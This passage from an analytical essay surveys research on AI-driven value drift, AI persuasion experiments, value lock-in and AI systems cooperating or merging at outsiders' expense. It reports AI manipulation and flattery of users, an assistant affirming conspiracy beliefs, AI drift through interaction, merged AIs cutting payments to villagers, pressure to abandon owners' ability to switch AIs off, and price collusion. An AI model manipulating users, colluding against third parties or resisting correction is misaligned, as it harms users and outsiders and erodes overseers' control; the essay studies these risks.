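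### Manipulation, flattery and culture

The most obvious risk is deliberate manipulation. Wei Dai expects that once many AI systems serve different owners, each owner will have a strong incentive to use AI to change other people's values, even if the targets lose more than the owner gains. He also expects manipulating people to be easier than protecting them. An attacker's AI can check whether the target has accepted an idea or started acting on it, which gives it a clear measure of success to learn from. A defender's AI has to separate manipulation from useful information and honest argument, and nobody knows how to define the difference. People could refuse all outside contact, but they would then lose the conversations that help them improve their moral views.

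At the extreme, this becomes memetic warfare, which Dai fears could leave everyone effectively insane. He thinks the contest favours people with simple values. Someone who cares only about the glory of their god can tell their AI to block any message that might change their mind, while someone who is unsure what is right has to keep listening. Dai admitted that he might be willing to manipulate people with simple values, especially if they were trying to manipulate him. If many people feel this way, a memetic war could start even among people who dislike manipulation.

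AI could also change people's values by trying to please them. Suppose a reader gives thoughtful articles 7 out of 10 and angry ones 6, but would give angry ones 9 after a month of reading them. Over a year, monthly ratings would total 84 for thoughtful articles and 105 for angry ones. An app trained to get the highest total would show the reader angry articles, and from the second month it would be giving the reader what they wanted. Christiano's definition of alignment leaves open whether an AI should serve the wishes its user has now or the ones the AI will create.

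Finally, values could change because AI produces more and more of what people read and discuss. This is the cultural part of gradual disempowerment, and it can happen without anyone manipulating people or any single product going wrong. If millions of people draft their letters, essays and speeches with the same few models, any slant in those models could spread to people who never use them.

### Human judgment on unfamiliar inputs

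An image classifier may label a photograph correctly, then get it wrong after a change too small for a person to see. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Machine-learning systems also tend to make mistakes in situations that differ from those they trained on. Dai argues that human values probably have similar weaknesses. People may judge sensibly only within a small range of situations and often judge badly outside it. *Human safety problem*, a wiki page on this idea, quotes a passage comparing a human to a badly designed AI "full of security holes" that has passed tests on only a very narrow range of inputs.

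An AI could push people outside that range while sincerely trying to help. It might give them power faster than their moral development can keep up, or invent entertainment far more addictive than today's video games. If they ask for help with ethics, it might produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai suggests that an AI searching for whatever its user would like most may in effect be searching for the inputs on which the user's judgment fails. He thinks ineffective charities may already work this way, by appealing to the part of the brain that estimates how much good we are doing.

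One researcher replied that the comparison is weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when something is wrong. Human reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike the ones we evolved in, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. Dai agreed that people can check intuition and reasoning against each other, and that they feel confused when the two disagree, but he argued that both can be wrong in the same direction, particularly when someone wants to believe the conclusion. He gave Nazism, cults and conspiracy theories as cases where human persuaders overcame both, and he doubts that these checks would protect people against a much better persuader.

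Another commenter trusted instinct more than reflection. If people believe a grand theory of society on which killing a class of people will bring a golden age, a gut feeling that this is wrong may be the only thing that stops them. The disagreement matters for any remedy, since an AI that encourages people to reason their way past their instincts would help if reflection is the better guide but do harm if instinct is.

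A third commenter thought the problem was unsolvable if people can never recognise these errors, and not real if they can, because their complete values were then never at fault. But people often recognise a mistake only after it has harmed them, as a gambler may after ten years of gambling. Recognising it late helps little if the damage is permanent, and the gambler might never recognise it if gambling had also changed what they regret.

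Dai's comparison is a good reason to expect some failures, but we can't use it to estimate how common they would be. It also shows why a cautious AI isn't a complete solution. When the AI doesn't know what its user would want in an unfamiliar situation, it may not be able to explain the choice without influencing the user's answer. It could then put off the decision and fall behind less careful rivals, or go ahead and risk corrupting the user's values.

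### Corruption or moral progress?

Most people are glad that their society's values have changed since the age of slavery, so we need a standard for telling bad changes from good ones. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) use authenticity, which they judge by whether a person's judgments and actions fit that person's own values. By values they mean deep principles that apply across many situations, rather than passing preferences. On their view, people must discover these values for themselves, and an AI that replaces a user's judgment with its own may disempower the user even if it is trying to help. They treat a user's later regret as a sign of disempowerment.

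Regret is a good test of whether someone should have sent a message, but a less reliable test of whether their values changed for the worse. Suppose an abolitionist persuades a slaveholder to free his slaves, and a cult persuades a student to leave her family. The slaveholder and the student would both have rejected their new values beforehand, and both are glad afterwards that they changed. We therefore can't use their approval, before or after the change, to tell which of them was corrupted.

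A better test is how the change happened. We can ask whether the persuader relied on falsehoods, whether the person was free to hear the other side, and whether they would keep their new view after learning exactly how the persuader had chosen the arguments. The slaveholder's change of view would probably pass this test, but the student's might not. Some alignment researchers go further and ask what people would conclude if they could choose whatever experiences they thought best for reaching correct views. That removes outside pressure, but two people might choose different experiences and reach opposite conclusions.

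The test also isn't perfect, since someone can adopt a good value because of a bad argument. And people disagree about which changes are improvements. Still, the test lets people with very different values object to the same methods, which is probably as much as a law or a company policy could use.

### AI against expert persuaders

We now have good evidence that AI can change opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. They didn't know whether their partner was a human or an AI. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. The table compares each group of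 human persuaders with AI, using people who had chatted about something non-political as the baseline.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then had another eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. These 43 still finished 4.1 points behind the AI.

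AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. When more of the claims were false, participants were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

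In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted everyone again in September 2026. Of the people in the first three experiments, 2,782 rated their attitudes again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect any effect of AI or human persuaders on donations.

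A single conversation therefore does little lasting damage, but people talk to AI repeatedly. If AI's effect faded at a steady rate, it would halve about every three and a half months, so a monthly conversation could keep someone well away from their original opinion. If most of the effect disappeared within days, maintaining it would take much more frequent conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters more for value drift than whether AI can beat a champion debater.

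They also measured small donations and opinions about policies, rather than values. A parent who changes their mind about a school policy may still want the same things for their children. The participants were paid to take part and talked with strangers, whereas outside an experiment many people would stop reading.

### Writing with AI

People may be less careful when AI is only helping them write. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested this in two experiments, which Dolan (2026) described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in schools. Some of them saw suggestions from an AI that the researchers had set to favour testing, and could press a key to accept them. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than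 those of people who wrote alone. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list shifted opinions less.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who had help from a biased AI shifted towards its position, while those without it didn't shift. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. About three quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

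The study measured only short-term effects, again measured opinions, and wasn't designed to show why people changed their minds. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this may happen because people who write with AI stop searching their own memory for ideas and start judging the ideas the AI offers. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete study, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help.

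The bias doesn't have to be political or deliberate. In another experiment, 118 people from India and the United States did writing tasks with and without suggestions from a Western-centric model. The suggestions led the Indian participants to adopt Western writing styles. Writing style is very different from values, but nobody would have asked for this kind of change and few people would notice it.

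### One and a half million conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied how AI affects people in ordinary use, rather than in experiments that set it up to influence them. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. On a four-step scale, its ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time.

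The most common severe problem was the potential for distorted beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users that they were the target of an elaborate conspiracy. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with this problem. Moderate or severe problems of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

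The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and later said things like "it wasn't me". They found no case in which a user's moral judgment had clearly become inauthentic.

That last result offers only limited reassurance, because the researchers saw single conversations and couldn't follow anyone's values over time. They also relied on signs such as regret, which a person whose values had really changed might not show. The study neither shows value drift nor rules it out. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*, so the two pairs may have had reasons to hope for different answers.

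The most worrying finding from Sharma and colleagues is that, among conversations users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Developers have often trained assistants on this sort of feedback, by building a model that predicts which answers people prefer and rewarding the assistant for producing them. Sharma and colleagues also found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes chose the more disempowering one. The share of such conversations in the feedback data also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who gave feedback could explain the rise.

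### When AI systems influence one another

AI systems might also develop a culture. Agents that work together can read each other's messages and reuse each other's notes, and developers may later train new models on the results. Habits that are useful or easy to copy would spread, as the "Sydney" character did. One forum commenter worries that such a culture could change completely within months or years without any person or AI steering it. The AI systems in charge of civilisation might then stop caring about human welfare, even if nobody had misused them and each system had been aligned with its users.

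Under Christiano's definition, an AI that has stopped trying to do what its user wants is misaligned, whatever the cause. This scenario is therefore a way for aligned systems to become misaligned after they have passed their tests. Testing each system alone could miss the problem, because the change comes from contact with other systems. In a milder version, every system would stay aligned, but thousands of agents could teach one another the same wrong idea of what people want and keep sincerely trying to provide it, like the assistant who keeps buying apples for someone who prefers oranges.

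If a model's values drift, developers can go back to a saved copy, a remedy that human societies lack. But someone has to notice the drift first, and the restored copy may pick up the same habits if it has to read the earlier model's notes to do its job. Researchers can't learn how likely any of this is from experiments on human opinions. They would need to run large groups of AI agents for a long time and check repeatedly whether the agents still treat people as they did at the start.

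### Could people protect themselves?

People could choose truthful assistants that warn them about manipulation. An assistant could also slow a persuader down by checking its claims and passing on only a short summary. This might help, as suggested by the experiment in which AI lost its advantage once it had to write like a human. But people have to want such an assistant, and users seem to like some of the conversations that distort their judgment. Many also can't tell which assistants are truthful. Most participants in the autocomplete study thought the biased assistant was balanced. Independent testing of assistants would therefore help more than leaving each user to judge.

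Rival persuaders might also cancel each other out, for example if two parties use equally good AI to push voters in opposite directions. This is plausible for elections, where both sides can usually pay for the same tools, and cheap AI could help small charities compete with richer opponents. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company supplying both sides could decide which positions its models will argue for. Rivals' effects also don't cancel out where they push the same way. If both parties win votes by making people angry, voters could become much angrier even if the vote doesn't change.

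The idea that pro-human content could compete with only 1% of the funding depends on people choosing what they read. One percent of an enormous supply may be more than anyone could finish, but it may hardly ever reach people if an app chooses for them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is. A small budget for good writing might therefore achieve little without some control over who sees it.

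Persuasion also has limits that have nothing to do with AI. People have little time, many hold their opinions firmly, and they may trust a friend more than a chatbot. These limits make sudden mass insanity unlikely, at least with anything like today's systems. They do less to prevent slow change through assistants that people use every day and come to trust like a friend. Some people might respond by locking in their values, but this would also prevent them from correcting their mistakes.

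### What lasting drift would look like

To show that AI was causing lasting value drift across a society, researchers would have to survey the same people for years about broad principles, such as how much strangers' interests matter, as well as particular policies. Changes in their answers would have to persist when they used AI less. The changes would also have to be larger among heavy users than among similar light users, which is hard to establish because people choose how much to use AI. A staggered launch, in which some regions got an assistant a year before others, would give a fairer comparison.

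The direction of the change would also be useful evidence. If two similar countries relied on assistants with different biases, and each country's values moved towards those of its own assistant, it would be hard to attribute the shifts to general social change. Researchers would still have to show that the change was for the worse, perhaps by telling people what caused it and seeing whether they wanted to keep their new values.

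This kind of research gets harder the longer researchers wait. Once nearly everyone reads, writes and argues with the help of AI, there will be few people who don't to compare them with, so it will be much harder to work out what people would have valued without AI.

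## Could people fix the wrong values in place?

Value lock-in is the danger that people can't get rid of bad values. It is the opposite of value drift, in which they lose good ones.

Protecting a society's values from change can also fix the wrong ones in place. The US Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and barred any amendment to that clause before then. Opinion moved against the trade, and Congress banned it from the first day it could. If the clause had been permanent, and enforced by something that never died or changed its mind, the trade might have continued. But a society that can rewrite any of its rules has little defence against a very persuasive AI that argues for bringing slavery back.

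### How long could values last?

Until now, anyone who wanted to fix values forever has had to rely on successors, who reinterpret the values they inherit and eventually die too. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in*, which the research group Forethought dates to October 2022, that AGI could remove this obstacle. They claim that people could preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values without loss, and build institutions that competently pursued those values for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

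Preservation is the easier part. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of a file containing a billion bits. Once a year it compares the copies and corrects each bit to match the majority. Suppose also that each bit in each copy independently has a 1% chance of flipping each year, a far higher error rate than that of real storage. With three copies, the majority value is wrong for about one bit in 3,400 each year. With 31 copies, the expected number of errors in the whole file over a trillion years is about 0.003.

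An accurate text can still be ambiguous, as two centuries of argument about the US Constitution show. An institution could instead store an AI that understood what its founders meant, and ask a fresh copy of it about each new case.

Enforcement is harder. The AI systems running the institution would have to learn new science without picking up new goals. They could check one another, but identical copies might all fall for the same bad argument. The institution would also have to survive its enemies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. A group of democracies could therefore lock in values by treaty, without a dictator.

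An institution needs a risk of collapse below about one in 14,000 per century to have an even chance of lasting a million years. No human institution has come close to showing that stability. The essay makes a good case that lock-in on this scale is technically possible, but whether anyone would get the necessary agreement is a separate question.

### Lock-in that nobody chose

Values might also become fixed without anyone intending it. Chatbots learn from what people write and then influence what people write next. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could make a whole population confident of something false, because the AI repeats people's own opinions to them and they mistake those opinions for new evidence.

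Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same number. Each person makes noisy measurements and also consults the AI, which combines everybody's opinions. The AI multiplies each person's stated confidence by a weight λ₁, and each person multiplies the AI's by λ₂, where a weight of 1 means taking it at face value. Every time an opinion goes from the people to the AI and back, the confidence behind it changes by a factor of

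(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

If this is below 1, the echoes die away and the measurements outweigh them. If it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially while evidence builds up only at a steady rate, so early mistakes become permanent. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to push it above 1.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because it proves only that the group won't settle on exactly the right number. The group could still end up very close. The theorem also assumes that nobody ever realises they are hearing their own views again. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking, and AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, would push the group toward the right number.

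They then ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum. The same model also played an expert authority, which read all their opinions and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, opinions converged towards one end of a scale from 0 to 1. In a run about the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9 over 200 rounds. But the simulated people had instructions about how far to trust the authority and received no outside evidence, so real people might well behave differently.

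Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had over a year on a site offering ChatGPT's models. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The site sometimes switched to a newer version of a model, and on the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. They also analysed the most active 1% of users, controlling for who the users were and how they used the site. All six versions of that analysis linked the switches to less variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

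Qiu and colleagues don't know why the drops happened, and something else may have changed on those dates. Messages also show what people asked about, which may differ from what they believed. For example, a student who asks only about abortion for a month may be writing an essay on it. The study is therefore weak evidence that chatbots narrow opinion, and it doesn't show that any narrowing would be permanent. But even temporary narrowing could do lasting damage if it happened while a government was deciding which values to make permanent.

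### How an obedient AI could serve a mistake

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, lists about a dozen moral errors that a rich and peaceful society could make. It might treat digital minds as property when they deserve rights. Or it might give each of them a vote and let them outnumber humans, which would be a disaster if human values matter in a way that theirs don't. It might fill space with blissful beings who have no friends, knowledge or freedom, an outcome that is close to ideal on some theories of wellbeing and close to worthless on others. Often, no choice is acceptable on every reasonable moral view.

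People could also make mistakes in how they tell an AI to reason, and an AI that does what they ask would act on those mistakes. Suppose its developers assign zero probability to the claim that software can suffer. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, the new probability is the old one multiplied by a number that depends on the evidence. Zero times anything is zero, so the AI could never learn that it was wrong. Or suppose they tell it to value benefits 1% less for each year they are delayed. It would then choose making one person happy today over making 20,000 people equally happy in a thousand years.

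Letting everyone vote on the right ethical system doesn't avoid these problems. As *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent-aligned AI* points out, somebody first has to decide who counts as a person, which voting system to use, and what to do if people's answers depend on how the question is asked.

In *The argument from philosophical difficulty*, Dai (2019) argues that deciding how to direct humanity's future requires answers to many philosophical questions besides those about AI safety. People could try to learn far more philosophy before developing technology any further, or try to work out how philosophical reasoning succeeds and program that into an AI. He thinks that both approaches, and the ones in between, have drawbacks and that none of them is easy.

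Different groups could also make separate mistakes. In Dai's scenario, each group colonises part of the universe and builds its own utopia. One might preserve its founders' religion forever, while another makes a trillion copies of the same happy mind. Both might have rejected these plans after more thought, but their AIs build what they ask for. Having many groups does make it more likely that at least one chooses well. If 20 groups each have an independent 10% chance, the probability is 88%, compared with 10% for a single world government. But the expected share of resources used well is still 10%, and the groups may have agreed not to interfere with even the worst utopias.

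### Protecting users from bad philosophy

Dai's list of AI risks includes the possibility that AIs under human control end up with the wrong values because of insufficient "metaphilosophical paternalism". Metaphilosophy is the study of how to do philosophy, including how to tell good answers from bad ones. Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Dai worries that AI may do too little to protect its users from bad ways of working out what they want.

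For example, a grieving man who owns a galaxy might ask his AI to fill it with monuments to his father and make the plan irreversible. An obedient AI would start building. A more paternalistic one might refuse to make anything permanent until he had heard the best objections and waited ten years. Even without knowing the best use of a galaxy, it could see that he was making the decision badly.

This fits awkwardly with intent alignment, because the AI would be overruling its user. Someone could answer that the man would want the delay on reflection. But then somebody has to define good reflection, and in practice that would probably be the company that trained the AI. If the company's theory of good reasoning were wrong and every AI enforced it, the theory would be locked in too. A compulsory delay seems safer than a compulsory method, since it leaves people free to reason as they like.

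### Can a good future lose most of its value?

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that humanity could avoid every obvious catastrophe and still lose most of what the future could have been worth. He illustrates this with numbers close to his own views: an 80% chance that humanity avoids extinction and other near-total losses this century, and a future after that worth 10% as much as the best one people could feasibly achieve. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. MacAskill doesn't claim that improving surviving futures should come first, because it may be much harder to make progress on.

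He and Moorhouse test the idea on a "common-sense utopia", where a hundred billion happy, free people live in peace among restored nature. They argue that even this society could lose most of its potential through one serious moral error, because errors may multiply.

The Forethought essay illustrates this with a simple model in which a future gets a score between 0 and 1 on each of several issues, and its value is the product of those scores. With five issues, a future that scores 0.9 on four and 0.1 on the other has an average score of 0.74, but its value is 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or about 0.07. If each score is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average value is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than 75% of the alternatives is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% is worth about 0.48.

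The result depends heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If a society got the same score on all five issues, the average value would be 1/6, and its chance of a future worth more than half would rise from about one in 1,300 to one in eight. Assuming independence looks too pessimistic, because a society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably also think carefully about population ethics.

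*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that the model includes no futures worse than nothing, although a future full of suffering could be. It adds that with hundreds of factors, the average future might be worth 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. Nobody knows how many factors to include, so the model is more useful for explaining how one flaw could ruin a future than for estimating the likely loss.

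In these essays, a future is "10% as good" as the best one if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who rates the common-sense utopia at 10% must therefore consider a gamble with an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction better than that utopia. Many people would find that absurd. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and say that it could be wrong to take a gamble even if it is better in this sense.

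Moorhouse and MacAskill base part of their defence on the size of the universe. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so if value grows in proportion to resources, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what is possible. On the view that one galaxy of happy people is already nearly as good as things can get, a great future is much easier to reach. They reply that many views of this kind still make a great future hard to reach, because if they count good and bad things separately, even a tiny proportion of bad things can remove most of the value.

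### Could people still find a great future?

A narrow target can be easy to hit if people aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common. With advanced AI, each person could run billions of simulations of their own reflection, all covering millions of years of thought. This should at least clear up the factual mistakes and bad logic behind many moral disagreements.

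Moral reflection might not make people agree, though. The essay compares it to walking. Two people who start together and walk ten metres must still be close, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. People now agree about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal, and that agreement may end once everyone has plenty of both. Past moral progress is also an uncertain guide, because victims of discrimination could protest and organise. Chickens can't, and people may design digital minds that never complain.

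AI might also be a poor adviser on these questions. In Forethought's interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discusses with Moorhouse whether AI's philosophical competence will lag dangerously behind its ability in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that developers can check whether a program runs but have no comparable test for a moral argument.

Trade could help even if people never agree. Suppose one group cares only about preserving the Milky Way as wilderness, while another wants as many happy lives as possible anywhere. If each owns half of every galaxy, the first can trade its share of the other galaxies for the rest of the Milky Way, and both get almost everything they want. Trade works badly when one group objects to what the other does with its share. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that partial agreement combined with trade is the most plausible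 way to reach a great future, but warn that threats and extortion could cancel the gains. These arguments raised MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from under 1% of what it might be to between 5% and 10%.

Some people doubt that any values are correct. MacAskill replies that his argument doesn't need objective moral facts, because "correct" can mean what someone would prefer after ideal reflection. People can still lock in values that they would have rejected after such reflection. But if ideal reflection leads people to different values, no single percentage describes how good a future is. The same future could be worth 90% to one person and 2% to another, which makes trade more important and agreement less likely.

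MacAskill proposes that society put off choosing a final destination and first reach "viatopia", a state from which people could guide themselves to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, the risk of extinction would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions thoughtfully. He also suggests making commitments explicitly temporary, as the framers did with the 1808 clause.

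Even this openness needs some protection against drift, because a persuasive movement might otherwise abolish free debate and end the period of reflection early. But permanent protection would lock in free debate, along with somebody's definition of it. That seems much less dangerous than locking in a whole moral code, because people could still use debate to find most of their other mistakes.

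## Could AI systems cooperate with one another at people's expense?

Trade could help groups with different values share the future, and AI could make deals between them much easier. But a deal that benefits everyone who makes it can still do great harm to people who had no part in it. European powers had fought one another for centuries, but they divided most of Africa among themselves with little fighting between them and gave Africans no say. AI systems that are better than people at cooperating could also make deals that harm outsiders, even if each system is loyal to its own user.

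### Why companies stop growing

Large companies have advantages over small ones, such as spreading fixed costs over more customers. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that companies nevertheless stop growing at some point, because the cost of getting people to work together rises faster than the number of people. Employees shirk, hide mistakes and build up their own departments, and the company has to pay managers and auditors to watch them.

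Suppose a company has fixed costs of $1 million a year, and conflicts cost it $2 a year for every pair of employees. With n employees, its overhead per employee in dollars is

1,000,000/n + (n − 1),

which is lowest at 1,000 employees. If AI cut the cost per pair by 99%, the best size would rise to 10,000. If the cost fell to zero, each extra worker would lower the overhead per worker, and the company could keep growing indefinitely.

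Dai thinks AI could bring this cost close to zero. If all the workers are copies of one AI aligned with the chief executive, none of them has private interests to protect, and managers can ask them for the truth. Judging by efficiency alone, he couldn't see why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy.

That conclusion holds only if the cost nearly vanishes. In the model, a company of a million workers is best only if the cost per pair falls by a factor of a million. Rohin Shah pointed out that some costs don't come from conflicting interests. When he worked at large companies, he didn't disagree with their aims, but their plans were too big and complicated for him to understand. Dai replied that each division could run almost like a separate company, with a chief executive who steps in only when divisions can gain by working together. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest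 are the larger cost.

### From one company to one country

Some of the mergers that AI would make practical would help customers. Suppose one company makes all the batteries and another makes all the electric cars, production costs nothing, and 100 − p people buy a car at price p. If the companies are separate, the battery maker charges 50 for a battery, the car maker adds its own margin and charges 75 for a car, and 25 people buy one. A merged company would charge 50 for a car and sell 50 of them, making a profit of 2,500 instead of the 1,875 that the separate companies make between them.

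Dai describes a much more extreme scenario, in which a country lets one AI run its whole economy. The AI might be aligned with a supreme leader or a small group, and countries that refused to do the same could fall behind.

Shah expected competition law to stop companies from getting that powerful. Dai answered that countries have such laws partly because oversized companies make an economy less efficient. If AI removed the inefficiency, a country with strict laws would fall behind. He also thought that laws against reducing competition might not cover mergers between monopolies in different industries. Shah guessed that courts would follow the spirit of the law, though he would want to ask a lawyer. He worried more about governments. Voters can tolerate a government that runs the economy if they can still remove it, but they may lose that power.

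Shah also asked what countries are competing for, since a less efficient country doesn't disappear. Dai said it would lose influence and might face military threats. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy looked as if it might outperform market economies, but admitted that this was also a warning about predicting the future from theory. The example seems to show the weakness of the pressure to copy a more efficient rival as much as its strength, because Western countries mostly kept their markets long enough to find out that the theory was wrong.

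A country would also need better AI than its rivals to dominate them this way. If several countries had equally good systems, each could reorganise its economy and none would gain a lasting lead.

### Merging two AIs

AI systems with different owners could also combine. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge, as Dai (2008) pointed out in *trade or merge?*. If they trade, they have to bargain, enforce contracts and accept that each side will hide information. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working in the owners' interests. Dai suggested that AIs would find merging much more attractive, because they could create a third AI to pursue a compromise between their goals.

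If U_A and U_B measure how well things go for the two sides, the new AI could maximise

w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B,

where the two sides agree on a weight, w, between 0 and 1.

For example, two mining companies want to dig in the same valley, and each has an AI aligned with its owners. The companies spend heavily on lobbying against each other. Both also pay the villagers for permission to dig, because a company that stopped paying would lose out to its rival. If the AIs merge, they save the lobbying money. They can also stop paying the villagers, which saves 30 but requires guards who cost 10.

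| Choice | Company A | Company B | Villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep competing | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Merge and keep paying the villagers | 50 | 50 | 30 |
| Merge and stop paying the villagers | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Whatever weights the companies agree on, the merged AI stops paying the villagers, because that is best for both companies. Each company doubles its gain, and the villagers get nothing because they no longer have a rival bidder. If the villagers had a third of the weight, the three choices would score 30, 43.3 and 40, and the AI would keep paying them. The companies would still do much better than under competition, but they have no reason to include the villagers unless somebody makes them do so.

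Merging could also weaken the laws that protect outsiders. Robin Hanson argued that people could retire comfortably among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai objected that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves.

He also suggested that an AI that lets its owner switch it off or change its goals may be unable to merge with one that doesn't, because the second AI could hand over its resources and then have the first AI's owner undo the deal. If merging brings a large advantage, owners who want to keep this control will be under pressure to give it up.

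Merging may be much harder than the formula suggests. Today's AI systems don't contain a clear description of their goals that could be combined with another system's, and nobody can reliably check a system's goals by inspecting it. An AI could also show its rival false code. Software that can copy itself anywhere may be harder to punish for breaking a promise than a person with one body. Two AIs might avoid some of these problems by building the new system together and inspecting every step, but they would need far better methods than people have now. Most of these problems don't affect Dai's argument about companies, because copies of one AI that serve the same person have no separate goals to combine.

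### One AI with several owners

Owners who share an AI may also expect different things to happen. If they have the same beliefs, a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the AI should maximise a weighted sum of their goals, with fixed weights. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proved that this no longer holds when the owners' beliefs differ. Unless the AI shifts weight towards the owners whose predictions come true, it will miss a policy that every owner would prefer.

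In one example, Alice and Bob share a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. An equal split gives each of them 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, which is in effect a bet on the cake's color.

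The robot multiplies each owner's starting weight by the probability that owner gave to what happened. If the weights start equal, a red cake makes them 9 to 1 in Alice's favour. Small differences can compound over time. If two countries share an AI with equal starting weights, and the same country gives a 60% chance to what happens each year while the other gives it 40%, the weights after ten years are about 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰).

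Alice and Bob can't both be right to expect 27. Whatever the cake's colour, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing, for a total of 30 rather than the 40 they would get by sharing. Bob will also want to cancel the deal once he sees a red cake. Critch and Russell say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful if the parties stay willing to honour them after the bets are settled. A country that had lost most of its weight might not be willing, and its citizens would suffer for their government's bad forecasts. A minimum weight for each country would protect them, although both governments might find the deal less attractive beforehand.

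Critch studied the problem mainly to prevent arms races. If two countries can't agree on how a shared AI should behave, each may rush to build its own and spend less time making it safe. A shared AI could avoid that race, but the theorem covers only the AI's owners, so countries outside the agreement would have no weight.

### Keeping prices high

Pricing experiments give the clearest evidence so far that AI systems can cooperate at outsiders' expense while following instructions. Economists had already shown that simple learning programs could keep prices high without communicating, but only after long training. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested whether language models would do the same without special training.

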